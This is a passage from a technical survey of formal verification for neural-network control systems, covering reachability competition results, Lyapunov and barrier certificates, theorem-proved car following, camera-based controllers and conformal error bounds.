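To show that a system is unsafe, a tool needs an actual run that violates the specification. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If one of them violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with sets, because ordinary simulation contains numerical errors. Reachability tools therefore give one of three verdicts: proved, violated or unknown. An "unknown" verdict is no proof of safety, but rejecting a controller because of it may mean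 discarding a good one.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

The yearly competition that supplied the cruise-control benchmark shows what these methods can do at present. Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools, which all ran on the same computer:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network and the reachable sets.
- CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, bounds the network with the linear relaxations of α,β-CROWN and follows the plant with Taylor models.
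- JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax, from Georgia Tech, treats the bounds themselves as the state of a larger system, so that one simulated run of the larger system encloses all runs of the original.

The 12 benchmarks are small. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so all are far smaller than the largest networks that tools have verified in isolation. The organisers reused the previous year's benchmarks, and the four tools proved, refuted and failed on essentially the same cases as before. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had already reported only one newly proved case between 2024 and 2025. The clearest progress in 2026 was in speed. JuliaReach finished one double-pendulum problem in 14 minutes instead of 40 after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

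The harder benchmarks divide the tools. Times are in seconds:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 | proved, 825 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | not proved |
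| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result listed | unknown |
| Cart-pole | proved from a smaller starting set, 227 | unknown | no result listed |

All four tools proved the cruise-control requirement, though immrax, which took 0.12 seconds, did so for a slightly different version of the loop. It computed one set of values for the distance between the cars and another for the required distance, and showed that the two sets never overlap. Treating the sets separately ignores the fact that both distances depend on the ego car's speed. The proof still works because the distance between the cars stays well above the required distance, even if the ego car never brakes.

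The quadrotor is a drone with 12 state variables, six of which are uncertain at the start. Its controller must bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CORA proved that it does in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour, because it split the starting set into 1,024 boxes by cutting three of the uncertain ranges into eight pieces each and a fourth into two. Cutting all six into eight would have made 262,144 boxes. JuliaReach found a proof only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Covering the original set would take 100⁶ (a trillion) boxes of that size, at about 10 seconds each.

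Nobody has solved the docking task, in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it nears its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit's nonlinear formula. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty. The spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second at the set's least favourable corner, where the limit is 0.403, so an over-approximation that is 2% too large already fails. JuliaReach did find a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which removes these near-violations. Simulations of the full task suggest that the controller is correct, but CORA's computed set grows explosively over time, so the verdict is strictly still unknown.

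In the cart-pole task, a cart must balance a pole upright and hold it almost perfectly still between the eighth and tenth seconds. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it runs for 500 rounds, compared with 50 for the cruise controller, and each round can add a little error. CORA succeeded with each of the four starting ranges cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set by volume.

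The running times do not include the work of choosing each tool's settings, which took people a lot of effort. The CORA team tuned the tool's parameters for every benchmark, and JuliaReach used different tolerances and splits for different problems. A company with a new controller would have to repeat that work and might not find a setting that succeeds.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

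In the navigation benchmark, a robot must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal after 6 seconds. The benchmark compares two networks for steering the robot. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the only intended difference is their training. The designers trained the standard network by ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a network through trial and error, one state at a time. They trained the robust network on sets of states instead, adjusting its weights according to how it behaved over each whole set.

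CORA took 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard network, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach verified only the robust network, and so did NNV the year before. The robust network is probably easier to verify because set-based training discourages commands that change sharply between neighbouring states, so the computed set widens less in each round.

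The difference is larger than most of the gaps between tools, and it suggests that a developer who needs a proof should plan for it before training starts. The comparison covers one small robot, though, and measures ease of proof, not whether the robust network drives as quickly or smoothly as the standard one.

The label "robust" does not guarantee that a controller meets its specification. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the "more robust" controller is the one that violates its specification, when the pendulum starts at the upper corner of the allowed set. That controller also has tighter limits to meet, so the result does not show that the other one is better.

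### Branch and bound over the whole loop

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each use one method to analyse the network and another to analyse the plant, and have to pass sets between the two. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) avoids this handover by laying out all the time steps as one graph, treating the plant's equations as extra layers of the network. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear term in those equations between two linear functions, much as linear relaxation encloses a ReLU. CLIPPER can then bound the state at step 30 directly in terms of the state at step 0.

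CLIPPER first quickly encloses the states at each step in a box. If these bounds are too loose to verify the property, it recomputes them over several steps at once, keeping the dependencies between steps. If they are still too loose, it branches, either by fixing whether a neuron is active, as network verifiers do, or by splitting the range of a state variable at any time step. It uses a score to estimate which split will tighten the bound most.

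Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, with the plant modelled in discrete time steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed reachable sets for the four problems whose specifications fail. It therefore handled ten problems, compared with eight for CORA, seven for immrax and four for CROWN-Reach. CLIPPER proved the cruise-control specification in half a second, while the other tools that proved it took between 10 and 111 seconds. CORA was faster on the navigation and unicycle problems, where the vehicle's heading turns. CLIPPER represents its sets as boxes aligned with the axes, which suffer from the wrapping effect. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking problems.

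The comparison somewhat favours the researchers who ran it, because they had to adapt competing tools to discrete time, which meant changing CROWN-Reach's source code. In the 2026 competition, where the plant runs in continuous time, CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 22 cases listed for it, and CORA verified the quadrotor case. The new figures are evidence about the discrete-time version of these problems and cannot replace the competition's results.

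CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks. On the unicycle problem, only seven of the network's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. Most of the looseness came from the plant's equations, so for controllers of this size, a better treatment of those equations would help more than a better network verifier. With the same number of pieces, allowing cuts in the middle of the run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than cuts at the start alone, but took somewhat more computing time.

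An earlier study of an emergency-braking system with an image-based controller divided the system's states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 "unknown", neither proved safe nor found to fail in simulation. In a separate experiment, Akinwande and colleagues proved 1,116 of these safe. One of their arguments does not depend on the network. It shows that in some cells the car would stop in time even if the controller never braked. The other 2,752 cells are still undecided.

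### Verdicts that depend on the model

In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the verdict can turn on how firmly the pilot responds. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and sinks towards it at one of four speeds. The vertical separation must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps. For most advisories the pilot may choose among three accelerations. Because some tools cannot follow every combination of choices, the organisers allow two simpler rules. The pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases:

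| Starting climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | proved | proved |
| −22.5 | proved | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated |

A hand calculation for the second row shows that a small difference in the pilot's acceleration separates the two verdicts. Suppose the system immediately advises the pilot not to descend, and repeats the advice. The permitted upward accelerations are then 8.05, 9.39 and 10.73 feet per second squared. A pilot who starts 129 feet above the intruder and always chooses 9.39 comes within about 103 feet of its altitude. With the same networks and starting state, a pilot who always chooses 8.05 comes within about 98 feet.

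Even the proof in the "worst" column does not cover every pilot, because the rule is based on only one step ahead. A pilot who mixes firm and gentle responses could bring the aircraft into a state where the networks give different advice.

The treatment of time can also reverse a verdict. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller must bring a leaning pendulum to an angle between 0 and 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a network that issues a command every 0.05 seconds. immrax cannot model sample-and-hold and assumes that the network reacts continuously. Under that assumption, a run from the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the safe range after half a second, so the controller fails. (immrax's result for another benchmark, the attitude control of a rigid body, is unclear, because Sasaki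 and colleagues list it as a violation and describe it as a proof.)

Akinwande and colleagues found the pendulum failing in a third version. Their plant follows the competition's rule for discrete time, in which the state jumps ahead in a straight line at each step:

x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt

f is the rate of change and Δt is the length of a step. Sampled runs of this discrete-time version violate the pendulum's specification. They also indicate that two goal-reaching specifications for a cart with a rotating weight fail, although the competition's tools proved both for continuous motion.

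These verdicts are consistent because each concerns a different mathematical system. The sample-and-hold version with continuous physics is the natural choice for a digital controller on a real pendulum, and the controller passes in that version. But it probably meets the specification by only a small margin, since the specification fails when the controller reacts continuously. None of the three versions includes the time a real computer takes to compute its command, so an engineer would need to add that delay and rerun the proof before relying on it.

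## Certificates that hold for unlimited time

The reachability proof for the cruise controller covers only 5 seconds, while a drive can last for hours. A certificate can cover a drive of any length. It is a function that assigns one number to each state. If the way that number changes over a single step, or at a single instant, meets a certain condition throughout a region of states, failure is ruled out at every later time. An engineer has to check the condition across that region but doesn't have to trace the system's behavior over time.

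### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen resting state x*, the equilibrium. It works like a measure of energy. For a plant and controller that together move the state from x to g(x) in one step, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give these conditions:

- V(x*) = 0
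- V(x) > 0 at every other state
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for some fixed κ between 0 and 1

After n steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value. This bound shrinks towards zero, and V is zero only at the equilibrium, so the state must approach the equilibrium.

For the one-variable controller that halves x at every step, naive interval bounds widened about 58-fold in ten steps. With V = x², however, the next value of V is (0.5x)² = 0.25·V, so the last condition holds with κ = 0.75 for every x and any number of steps. For a plant that moves continuously, that condition instead requires V's rate of change to be at most −κV.

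The conditions usually hold only near the equilibrium, so engineers pick a box around it and a threshold ρ, and check the conditions on the set S of states in the box where V is below ρ. They must also show that no single step from S leaves the box, because a run could otherwise reach unchecked states. If both checks succeed, the next state is in the box and has a lower V, so it is also in S, and the same argument applies to every later step. S is then part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles at the equilibrium.

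All this reduces to one condition: for every x in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and g(x) stays in the box. The controller, the plant and V form a single function, so network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can check this condition. In continuous time, the check usually leaves out a tiny zone around the equilibrium, where V and its rate of change are both close to zero. The proof then shows that every run enters that zone and stays there.

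### Barrier certificates

Safety does not require the system to settle, only to keep away from certain states. For a continuously moving system, a barrier certificate B must meet three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 at every allowed starting state
- B > 0 at every unsafe state
- wherever B = 0, B is falling, whatever the disturbance

To reach an unsafe state, a run would have to take B from zero or below to a positive value. B would have to cross zero at a moment when it was not decreasing, which the last condition forbids.

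Suppose wind w pushes on a system with one state variable:

dx/dt = −x + w

The wind never exceeds 0.5 in either direction, x starts between −1 and 1, and states beyond 2 on either side are unsafe. Take B = x² − 1, whose rate of change is

dB/dt = 2x·(−x + w) = −2x² + 2xw

Where |x| = 1, the first term is −2 and the second is at most 1, so the rate is at most −1. No run can therefore cross |x| = 1, so the system stays safe for ever, however the wind varies within its limits.

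A steady wind of 0.5 holds x at 0.5, so a Lyapunov function could not prove that x settles at 0. Li and colleagues' tutorial handles such cases by letting the disturbance add at most ν to V at each step. If ν ≤ κρ, then from any state with V ≤ ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The run therefore stays in the set where V ≤ ρ, even though x does not settle at 0.

### A stronger wind than the proof assumed

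If the wind instead blows steadily at 2.5, x approaches 2.5, where the equation balances. A run that starts at 1 passes the limit of 2 after about 1.1 units of time. The proof was correct, but it relied on a wrong assumption about the wind. A better certificate could not help, because the system is unsafe in this wind.

At lower wind speeds, the choice of certificate matters. B = x² − 1 works only for winds below 1. With B = x² − 4, the rate at |x| = 2 is at most −8 + 4|w|, so the same system is provably safe in any wind below 2. At a wind of 1.5, the system is safe, but an engineer who tried only B = x² − 1 would have no proof of it.

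Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as the link between a result about a model and a fact about a deployed system. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers and found that researchers often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely state those about neural components. The assumption in the wind example is easy to check because it is a single inequality that an anemometer could test. The assumption that a camera reports the position correctly is much harder to test, and a storm that violates the wind assumption may violate this one too.

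### Training, checking and retraining

For one variable, an engineer can guess a certificate. For larger systems, an established method called sum-of-squares programming searches among polynomials, but Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, note that it generally needs the plant's equations to be polynomial too. A neural network can represent many more shapes. Researchers therefore train one network as the certificate, often together with another as the controller, in a loop:

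1. Train the candidate on sample states, with a penalty wherever it violates a condition.
2. Search for a state where it still fails, by following the gradient of the violation or by running a verifier.
3. Add that state to the data and retrain.
4. When the search finds nothing more, ask a sound verifier for a proof over the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, return to step 3.

A weight on a spring with friction shows how a counterexample guides retraining. Its position x and velocity y follow dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x − y. The candidate is V = x² + c·xy + y², where c is the only number to train. With c = 0, V is proportional to the physical energy, and its rate of change is −2y². The search finds a violation at x = 1, y = 0, where the spring is stretched and the weight is momentarily at rest. Friction takes no energy from a weight at rest, so V is not falling there. For any c, the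 rate at that state is −c, so retraining has to make c positive. With c = 1, the rate is −x² − xy − y² = −V, so the condition holds everywhere with κ = 1.

Real networks have thousands of weights, and removing one violation can create others. The loop repairs a candidate well when it nearly works. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that from a poor start, counterexamples accumulate until training fails. Its method adds a stage before the loop, which samples states on both sides of the estimated edge of the region of attraction and enlarges the training box as runs from inside the region converge. On a cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the box, so nearly every random sample would have fallen outside it. The method produced regions 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than earlier methods did.

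Training can also meet the conditions in a useless way, by pushing V above ρ almost everywhere so that hardly any states remain in S. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) add a penalty when too few sampled states lie in S. Their main change is to train on boxes of states as well as single points. For each box, they use a method from verification to compute an upper bound on the worst violation, and training lowers that bound. If a box remains too hard, they split it in two. The final verification starts from these boxes, so it does not have to repeat the splitting.

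### How large the verified systems are

Shi and colleagues report the following results in a paper last revised in April 2026. The shares are calculated from the volumes they report.

| System | State variables | Verified share of box | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 58% | 3.3 minutes | 3 seconds |
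| Cart-pole | 4 | 8% | 49 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| Drone taking off and landing | 6 | 0.9% | 1 hour | 16 seconds |
| Hovering quadrotor | 6 | 1% | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds |
| Quadrotor with estimated state | 8 | 0.1% | 2 hours | 48 minutes |

Measuring by volume exaggerates the decline, because a region that spans 46% of the box in each of six directions fills only 1% of the box's volume. Even so, if a gust pushes a drone outside the verified region, the drone is not guaranteed to recover, although it may in practice.

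The previous best method took 8.9 hours to verify the eight-variable quadrotor, and the region it verified was 164 times smaller. The gain depends on reusing the training boxes, since the verifier timed out after 12 hours without them. The number of boxes α,β-CROWN examined still grew quickly with the number of variables, from 12 for the pendulum to 154 million for the hovering quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with an estimated state.

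These robots are mathematical models, and both quadrotors move only in a vertical plane. The quadrotor in the reachability competition has 12 state variables, but its proof covers only 5 seconds. Shi and colleagues say that their work, like earlier work on Lyapunov stability, is limited to systems with few state variables, and they expect that some systems will have too many to verify at all.

Faster checking is raising that limit. In continuous time, a verifier must bound the slope of the certificate network as well as its value, because the certificate's rate of change over time depends on its slope. Vertovec and colleagues extended linear relaxation to bound slopes and verified larger barrier networks than general-purpose logic solvers could handle. Li and colleagues' two-stage method used similar bounds and ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than one such solver, dReal. For its entry to the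 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the α,β-CROWN team reports a further cut of more than half in running time on Lyapunov problems.

### Proving the physics once with KeYmaera X

A certificate trained together with a controller needs a new check whenever engineers retrain the controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) divides the work so that the proof about the physics does not involve the network. Its example is a car that follows another in a single highway lane and uses a network to choose between braking, idling and accelerating.

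This is a hybrid system, one that combines continuous motion with sudden decisions. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such systems, in which a program may contain differential equations alongside ordinary commands. Put in words, the theorem has the form

safe start → [(control; motion)*] no collision

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of this program", and the star repeats the two parts any number of times. A run may stop at any moment, so the formula covers every moment of a trip of any length.

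The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. Here the invariant is that if both cars braked now, the ego car at its weakest guaranteed rate and the lead car at its strongest, they would stop at least a car's length apart. From this, Prebet and colleagues derive a rule that permits a command only if the ego car could still stop safely after the longest possible delay before its next decision.

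As an illustration, let both cars travel at 30 metres per second and be 5 metres long. The ego car can always brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder, the lead car never brakes harder than 8, and the controller decides at least once a second. The ego car needs 90 metres to stop and the lead car about 56. Measured from front bumper to front bumper, the rule then gives these distances:

| Command | Distance must exceed |
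|---|---|
| Brake at 5 or harder | 39 metres |
| Hold speed | 69 metres |
| Accelerate at 5 | 104 metres |

Holding speed uses up another 30 metres before the next decision. Accelerating uses slightly more and leaves the car braking from a higher speed.

People wrote the model and guided the proof, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checked each step. The proof for the follower car runs in about 15 seconds. The braking limits, speed limit and reaction time are symbols in the proof, so it holds for any values that satisfy a few stated inequalities.

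The remaining check is that the network chooses a command the rule permits in every state that satisfies the invariant. This property covers a single decision and does not involve time, but it contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Prebet and colleagues used their own tool, NCubeV, which can handle them and can also list every region where a network fails.

Both trained networks failed. For the first, the tool returned 14,917 regions of unsafe decisions in 3.6 hours. The car controlled by that network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs with a hard-braking lead car, although every run started from a state where a crash was avoidable. There were no crashes when a monitor overrode forbidden commands.

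The second network makes a stronger case for proof. Its training included many emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking lead car without crashing. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes. The test runs had therefore missed many real failures, although the crash counts can't be read as accident rates because the starting states were chosen for being dangerous.

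A few dozen to a few hundred of the simulated crashes happened even when the ego car braked fully, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

The theorem also assumes that neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit, and that no car changes lane. It further assumes that the controller knows both cars' positions and speeds exactly, and that other software turns the controller's choice into the right acceleration. With more cars, the network check assumes that each car beyond the lead car is faster than the one behind it.

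### When no certificate turns up

If a system can reach an unsafe state from an allowed start, it has no barrier certificate, but the learn-and-check loop can run indefinitely without showing that none exists. In that case, a simulation that reaches an unsafe state is better evidence than the loop's failure to find a certificate. If the system is safe, a certificate may exist in a shape that the chosen network cannot represent or that training does not find. Theory is of limited help in finding it. Zubov's theorem, which Li and colleagues use to guide their sampling, describes a function that marks the exact edge of the region of attraction, but the function's value at each state depends on the whole future run from that state, so computing it exactly would require knowing how every run ends.

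Contact and friction cause a different problem, because a certificate is only as reliable as its equations. When a gripper closes on a piece of debris or a robot's foot strikes the ground, velocities change almost instantly, by amounts that depend on stiffness, shape and surface. Differential dynamic logic can express such jumps, but it is hard to find bounds on them that hold for the real object and are still narrow enough for a proof to succeed.

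The same choice arises with tyre grip. Suppose the ego car in the illustration meets a patch of ice and can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It now needs 150 metres to stop instead of 90, and the proof no longer applies. Because the theorem is symbolic, an engineer can assume the lower braking rate from the start and keep the guarantee. The car must then stay at least 99 metres behind the lead car, even on dry roads, and other drivers would keep moving into a gap of that size.

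## Putting cameras and large models inside the proof

Prebet and colleagues' theorem about the car-following network assumes that the controller knows both cars' positions and speeds exactly. A controller that works from camera images receives only a grid of pixel values. In its closed loop, the camera turns the state of the world into an image, the network turns the image into an action, and the action moves the plant to its next state. The network's weights define the second step and the plant's equations define the third, but no equation defines the first.

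A single state can produce a huge number of images. When a car is 30 metres behind a stationary truck, the camera image depends on the light, the rain, dirt on the lens and the truck itself. The image is h(s, ξ), where s is the state and ξ is everything else that affects the picture. Nobody can write down h or list every ξ. Assuming that any image can occur in any state would be sound but useless, because the images allowed behind the truck would then include an empty road, for which the controller rightly does not brake.

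Researchers therefore replace the camera, or the camera and the perception network together, with something they can analyse. The proof then covers the replacement, and it applies to the real system only to the extent that the replacement resembles it.

### A generative network in place of the camera

The early work in this area concerned an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced the aircraft's wing-mounted camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, one that produces images and one that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables that account for other differences between images, such as whether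 a dash of the centre line is in view. The generator and controller together form one network that turns these numbers into a steering angle, which existing tools can bound.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell they bounded the steering angle over all latent values and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. For aircraft starting anywhere on the 20-metre-wide runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stayed there. The analysis could not rule out that aircraft starting close to the edge and pointing outwards would leave the runway.

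The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but that set is narrow. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale and replaced the original generator with a smaller imitation. They also cut the latent variables' range from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced faulty images near the extremes. To check what the generator left out, they computed how closely it could match each training image. This check can reveal a missing dash on the centre line, but not a type of weather absent from the training images.

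### Emergency braking with a learned renderer

The emergency-braking study that left 3,868 of its 10,000 cells undecided used a GAN too. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since decided every cell of the version with grey images and most cells of a colour version:

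| Replacement for the camera | Method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | earlier study | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

All but three of the undecided cells in the last row are ones that the researchers had not yet analysed.

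Their procedure first samples runs in search of a collision. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets forwards, splitting them where they are too loose. It also works backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one, and checks that the forward set contains none of them. This backward analysis proved 3,774 of the grey version's cells safe.

In the benchmark's equations, the car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared without braking and at 7.93 with full braking. A rough calculation from these figures shows that the car collides even with full braking from about 3,200 of the cells, and stops in time without braking from about 3,800. The network's interpretation of the camera images can therefore change the outcome in only the remaining 3,000 or so.

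The world model in the last row is a small network that draws an image from the state and a few latent variables. Unlike the latent variables in a GAN, these represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a range of values corresponds to a stated range of conditions. The proof lets the conditions change freely from one image to the next, so it covers more variation than a real drive would include. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the model's colour images scored 0.82 against frames it had not seen in training, compared with 0.49 for a GAN with 130 times as many parameters. But all the frames came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links the model to a real camera.

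### Scenes built from geometry

An engineer can also calculate the image from the laws of optics. In the simplest camera model, an object of width W at distance d appears f·W/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 500, a truck 2.5 metres wide and between 20 and 22 metres away appears between 57 and 62.5 pixels wide. A tool can turn such ranges into bounds on each pixel and pass them to the network.

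*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a map of this kind from states to images and proves that the resulting reachable sets are sound. The guarantee covers every image the geometric model allows. It needs no training images, so gaps in a data set cannot undermine it, but someone has to describe the scene. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) objects that explicit sensor models miss the randomness of real sensing, such as stray reflections of lidar rays.

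### Contracts that bound the perception error

If the perception network outputs a physical quantity, the proof can leave out images. The engineer writes this output as the true value plus an error v and asks how large v may be. A perception contract is a bound on v that is tight enough for the closed-loop proof to succeed.

Take the one-variable controller that removes half of x at each step, and let it act on an estimate x + v:

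x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5·(x(k) + v(k)) = 0.5·x(k) − 0.5·v(k)

If x lies between −1 and 1 and the error never exceeds ε, the absolute value of the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.5ε. The system therefore stays between −1 and 1 forever if ε is at most 1.

This proof covers only the controller and the plant. It gives the perception team a target but does not show whether the network meets it, and the answer may depend on the weather. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses that dependence with a probabilistic error model, and weakens the safety guarantee when that model probably does not fit a new environment.

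### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis with uncertain estimates

For a nonlinear system, finding the largest tolerable error takes more than one line of algebra. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the perception error as an opponent that always picks the most harmful value within its bounds. Their method gives each state x a value V, the smallest margin to failure that this opponent can force before a final time T. On the taxiing aircraft, the margin l(x) is 10 metres minus the distance from the centre line. In small time steps, the calculation runs backwards:

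- V(x, T) = l(x)
- V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(x′, t + Δt), where x′ is any state the aircraft can reach from x in one step under an allowed error

If V is positive, no allowed sequence of errors leads to failure. As the time step shrinks, these formulas become a partial differential equation, which a computer solves approximately on a grid of states. The standard theory assumes the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by fixing the controller in advance, which leaves only errors and outside disturbances to be chosen.

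The bounds on the taxiing network's error are set wide enough to include a chosen share of the errors measured on simulated runway images. With bounds that include 99.68% of these errors, an aircraft that starts on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With bounds that include 99.7%, it leaves the runway in the worst case, although controllers with other steering gains still keep it on. The calculation took at most two seconds, so engineers can use it to choose the gains.

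99.68% is the share of images for which the error stays within the bounds, not the probability of a safe run. If the camera took 20 images a second, a 20-second run would contain 400 images, and on average 1.3 of them would produce an error outside the bounds. One such error would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

Lin and colleagues also studied a lunar rover whose position error grows by 0.1 metres for every second it drives without headlights. Ten thousand random simulations from each grid state missed many of the states from which a collision was possible. In a simplified version with one obstacle, the set-based tool NNV marked 1.9 to 3.2 times as large a region as potentially unsafe as their grid-based method did. Their method suits only systems with few state variables, because the number of grid points grows with each added variable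 as fast as the number of boxes in a split starting set.

### Error rates from a table

Worst-case errors can be so large that no controller passes. A model of how often each error occurs can still yield a useful probability. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built one for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They sorted headings into three classes, ran the network on 11,108 images and counted its answers:

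| True heading | Network: straight | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table and a similar one for position replace both camera and network. A program called a probabilistic model checker combines the tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and computes the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network makes no difference, because the calculation uses only its answers. But the percentages are estimates, and with confidence intervals added, the analysis could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

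The resulting probability applies to a coarse model in which each new error depends only on the aircraft's current state, but real errors can persist. In the model, an aircraft that keeps heading left is misread as heading straight twice in a row with a probability of 0.043², or about 0.2%. If low sun causes the first error, it will probably cause another on the next image, and the true probability could be close to 4%.

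Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images represent the conditions in service. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much this matters by comparing bright and dark images. For an aircraft on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet gave the right answer 964 times in bright conditions and one particular wrong heading 44 times. In the dark, it gave the right answer 499 times and that wrong heading 621 times.

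### Deriving the conformal bound

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers have measured 999 perception errors, called the calibration errors, and want a bound that a new error will exceed at most 1% of the time. They sort the 999 errors by size and take the 990th smallest. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Add the new error to the list. If all 1,000 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.
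2. The new error is within the bound if its rank is 990 or lower.
3. The probability of that is 990/1,000, or 99%.

For N calibration errors and a miss rate α, the bound is the error whose rank is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that rank is larger than N, the method gives no finite bound. A 1% miss rate therefore requires at least 99 calibration errors. The derivation makes no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

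### From single images to whole runs

A safety proof requires the bound to hold at every step of a run. If the miss rate is 1% per image, the chance of at least one miss in 100 images can be as high as 100 × 1% = 100% by the union bound, so the per-image rate gives no guarantee for the whole run. Even if the errors were independent, about 63% of runs would contain a miss. To reach 1% for the whole run in this way, engineers would have to limit the miss rate to 0.01% per image, which takes at least 9,999 calibration runs and gives very wide bounds.

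A better method treats each run as a single measurement. Engineers record 999 runs, note the largest error in each, and use the 990th smallest of these maxima as the bound. The error in a new run then stays within the bound from start to finish with at least 99% probability. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

This bound has to cover the largest error in a run, so it can be too loose at other moments. Suppose a braking car's estimate of the distance to an obstacle is off by up to 4 metres when the obstacle is far away and by at most half a metre when it is near. A single bound would allow a 4-metre error even just before the obstacle, and the proof would probably fail.

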